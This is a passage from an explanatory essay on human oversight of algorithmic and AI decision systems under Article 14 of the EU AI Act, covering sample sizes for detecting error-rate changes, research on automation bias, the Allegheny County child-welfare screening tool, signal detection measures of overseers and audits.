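This duty falls on the supplier, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no standard for how many of a system's errors an overseer should catch. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check helps most if the two people make unrelated errors. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both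 would confirm only 4% of them. If the same resemblance fools both people, the figure could be as high as 20%.

Suppliers do not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. For stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

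The same amendment relaxed the rule that organisations supplying or using AI must ensure their staff know enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### What one overseer's cases can reveal

Suppose an official at a benefits office checks ten of a system's predictions a week and soon finds out whether each was right. After three weeks, all 30 predictions were right. If the system's true error rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)<sup>30</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* is 9.5%. The official can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 10%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without an error, or 30 weeks of checks.

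Noticing that a system has become worse takes longer. Suppose the error rate has been 5% for years, and a software update doubles it to 10%. The number of cases needed to detect the change is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 · √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 · √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]²

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the old error rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> the new one. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The answer is about 150 cases, or 15 weeks. The official would expect seven or eight errors in 150 cases at the old rate and 15 at the new one, and should raise the alarm at about 12. This assumes that somebody already knows the old rate. An official who also has to estimate the old rate needs about 340 cases from before the update and 340 from after it.

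If the update affects only self-employed claimants, who make up 5% of cases, the official needs 150 cases from that group. To collect them, the official would have to go through 3,000 cases, which would take nearly six years. The overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 5.25%. Twenty officials who pooled their records would reach 3,000 cases in 15 weeks.

The official also has to choose the right group to test. Applying this test separately to 20 groups gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Pooled records also help with this, because the office can use half of them to find a group whose results look suspicious and the other half to test that group.

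One overseer can detect a gross fault much sooner. If the update makes the system wrong about every self-employed claimant, there is a 79% chance that at least one such claimant will be among the next 30 cases. A single error, like the missed parcel in the closed depot, may justify an investigation if a working system would almost never make it. An experienced official may well recognise such an error, but nobody can tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one by intuition after a few weeks' work.

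### The case against relying on human oversight

An overseer who knows a system's error rate still has to decide which outputs to override. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, court rulings and guidance documents, including the EU's draft AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research contradicts this.

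People often follow inaccurate advice and reject accurate advice. London police who reviewed matches from a live face-recognition system judged them correct at three times the real rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. To override the algorithm sensibly, an official who is right 70% of the time has to recognise the unusual cases where they judge better than a system that is right 85% of the time, which is harder than just making a prediction.

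Green also doubts the usual remedies. In several studies, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Oversight rules may also do harm by making a poor system seem safe and shifting the blame to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match. The police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Before a public agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to obtain approval through public review.

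### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

The best-known counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculates from government records. The county later discovered a fault that had replaced some of the algorithm's inputs with zeros. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

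The workers did not follow the scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. For the highest-risk reports, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. They investigated 66% of the reports with this label, but 57% of those that had received it by mistake. Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores.

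Later home visits supported the workers' decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and to 15% of the others. No such results exist for families the county did not investigate, so this evidence suffers from selective labels.

Besides the score, the workers had good information from the caller's account and the county's database, which still held the correct data. There they could find, for example, an earlier case of neglect that the score had left out. Many had learned to read these records before the tool existed. The tool also showed them only the score, and seeing its faulty inputs might have discouraged them from checking the originals. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe these conditions helped, but they could not test any of them because they were analysing past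 decisions.

Errors of this kind were also unusually easy for workers to spot. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the algorithm would have produced with the right inputs. Those inputs were in the database, so a careful worker could notice that the score didn't fit. An algorithm can also be wrong when all its inputs are right, because it gives a cue the wrong weight or because the outcome is hard to predict. The study provides much less evidence that workers can spot those errors. Its results are therefore compatible with most of Green's argument, and Green cites the study as an exception.

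Overseers seem to need information that the system lacks or has misread. Without it, they can only reassess the same cues, which the system probably weighs better.

### Overriding wrong outputs without spoiling right ones

An overseer can catch every error by overriding every output, so counting the errors caught is not enough to judge their performance. Psychologists have used signal detection theory to separate people's ability to recognise a relationship from their readiness to report one. The theory can also describe oversight, where the signal is a wrong output. An overseer's performance depends on *h*, the share of wrong outputs they override, and *f*, the share of right outputs they override.

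The usual measure of ability is

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is zero for someone who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often. One overseer might override 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, while a more reluctant colleague overrides 30% and 2%. Both have a *d*′ of about 1.5, so they are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and differ only in how much doubt they need before they act.

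The table shows how accurate the final decisions are if there are two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong answer makes it right.

| Accuracy of the system alone | With the readier overseer | With the more reluctant overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 78% |
| 90% | 87% | 91% |

The overseer who overrides more readily is better for the weak system but makes the strong one worse, fixing 6 errors in 100 cases and adding 9. In general, overriding improves accuracy only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *h* is the overseer's chance of overriding a wrong output, *f* is their chance of overriding a right one, and *a* is the system's accuracy. For a system that is right 90% of the time, an overseer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The threshold is lower if the errors the overseer fixes are more serious than the ones they add.

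Green describes European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. But by the arithmetic above, a good overseer of a very accurate system should hardly ever override it. Nobody can judge an overseer by how often they override the system without also checking which outputs were wrong.

By the same measure, the Allegheny workers had a *d*′ of roughly 0.8 for recognising displayed scores of 11 to 15 that were too low, based on investigation rates of about 60% and 30%. They declined to investigate 43% of reports mistakenly labelled "mandatory" and 34% of all reports with that label, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.2. These figures probably understate the workers' skill, because a worker may have good reasons not to investigate a report even when its score is right. Still, the figures suggest that workers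 detected some wrong scores and missed many others.

### Feeling able to predict a system

People may also be mistaken about how well they understand a system. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system seems to its users. Users rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," on a seven-point scale. Some statements concern whether the user has seen enough responses, and others whether the system behaves consistently. The distinction is useful for an overseer because more experience can fill gaps in a person's knowledge but cannot make a random system predictable.

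Schuff and colleagues asked 200 people to predict the outputs of a system that classified the sentiment of texts. The researchers varied whether the system explained its outputs and how much randomness it contained. Explanations changed how predictable people thought the system was, but not how well they predicted its outputs. Randomness made people's predictions worse without making the system seem less predictable to them.

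People who found the system more predictable also tended to predict it better, but those who trusted it more tended to predict it less well. An organisation that wants to know whether its overseers understand a system should therefore ask them to predict what it will do in new cases. Even overseers who can do this need outcome data to learn which outputs will be wrong.

### Warnings about AI error

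Article 14 expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and the easiest way to encourage this is a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings, with 616 participants in total. Participants classified images of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. For the first 60 samples, most participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI. These were correct for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mixture of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

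The table shows how often participants misclassified the mixture that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and message | With the AI's advice | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
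| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: Warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning worked in the second experiment but had almost no effect during the advice phase of the third, which repeated the procedure with new participants. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning stopped people from copying the AI's bias after it was turned off, because warned participants then no longer differed reliably from the unassisted group. But they didn't differ reliably from the unwarned participants either, so the third experiment provides only weak evidence of a benefit.

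The advantage of stating an error rate instead of an accuracy rate is also uncertain. People who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but chance could explain the difference. The only reliable difference was between people who read "20% wrong" and those given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the advice phase. Stating the error rate takes no extra effort, so it may still be worth doing.

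These participants could see the cells, which gave them all the information they needed to reject the bad advice, and people without the AI rarely misclassified these samples. So having the kind of information that the Allegheny workers had does not guarantee good oversight. The workers had practised without the algorithm and were making decisions about real children, while the participants had just learned an invented task. We cannot tell from the studies which of these differences mattered.

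Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not protect participants from its bad advice either. In the first experiment, the group that received no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet this group followed its bad advice most often.

A warning may also make people reject good advice. If so, it has made them more willing to override the system without making them better at spotting errors. The experiments could hardly detect this effect, because most samples with correct advice were so easy that nobody had a reason to disagree. Vicente and Matute mention another study in which a warning about bias made people trust a model less even though the model was fair.

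Overseers can also pick up a system's mistakes over time. In the third experiment, after the AI was removed, people who had used it were more likely than the unassisted group to classify ambiguous samples in the direction of its bias. In the first two experiments, the warnings made no reliable difference to how people classified such samples. An overseer who has adopted the system's bias will agree with it more often, and that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the system is right.

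### Outcome tables, audits and known weak spots

Warnings about bias describe errors in general, while other remedies, such as a complete table of outcomes, give overseers facts about a particular system. The table shows results after the system gave a warning next to results after it gave none. The evidence for such tables is encouraging but indirect. In the experiment on projects and test results, a summary of all the outcomes corrected people's mistaken estimates, and brief instruction in scientific method seemed to work better with totals on one screen. But the plain table in the headache study did little, so an overseer's table should show both rates explicitly, for example "late after a warning: 80%; late without a warning: 80%".

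Someone has to collect the outcomes of cases without a warning before anyone can make such a table. If the courier firm's manager checked ten random parcels that had no warning during the strike, about eight would be late. With a useful system, where only 10% of such parcels were late, the manager would expect one. Ten checks would distinguish the two systems more than 99% of the time.

Audits have to be much larger when misses are rare. The formula used for the benefits office requires about 390 randomly chosen cases to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of misses among cases without a warning. Random selection matters more than the exact number, because staff who choose which cases to check will probably choose the suspicious ones. A lender that refuses everyone with a warning can audit its warnings only by approving a few of those applicants at random.

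An audit with enough cases can also show where a system fails, and an employer can teach this to overseers. The tissue experiments suggest why this might help. People who are told only that 20% of recommendations are wrong can't tell which ones to reject, so someone who is 75% sure of their own answer should still follow the AI. They could identify and reject the errors if they were told that the AI is always wrong about one mixture of cells. Vicente and Matute did not test such a message, and real systems rarely fail so predictably. The advice would also need regular updates, since a software change could fix one weakness and introduce another.

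Employers can also ask overseers to write down their own judgment before they see the system's output. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved people's use of algorithmic advice. This takes time on every case, but it keeps the first judgment independent. It also gives the organisation a record of how accurate its overseers are without the system, which it needs to judge whether their overrides are likely to help.

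### What individuals can do and what needs pooled records

An overseer can compare an output with the original documents, use information the system doesn't have, refuse to act on a suspicious output, and report an error that a working system should never make. These tasks require time, skill and authority, but no statistics. One person can therefore meet the parts of Article 14 about overriding and stopping a system, if the employer allows it.

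Overseers who are required to understand a system's limitations and monitor its performance need more than their own experience, because no individual sees enough cases to measure a low error rate, detect a small change or compare groups of people. The supplier or the organisation using the system has to combine the predictions, overrides and outcomes from many overseers and give the overseers the results. It also has to decide how serious each kind of error is, since this determines how readily overseers should intervene.

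Working conditions also affect oversight. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice, while holding people accountable reduced it. How supervisors judge caseworkers may also explain why caseworkers in the Swiss employment offices did not respond to predictions as intended. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Suppliers can add on-screen warnings, for example, but they don't set officials' workloads.

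Pooling records could also have helped in Allegheny County. Workers there rejected many of the faulty scores one at a time, apparently without recognising that the errors had a common cause. If they had noted a reason whenever they disagreed with a score, someone reading all the notes might have seen that the scores repeatedly left out information that was in the database, and found the fault sooner.
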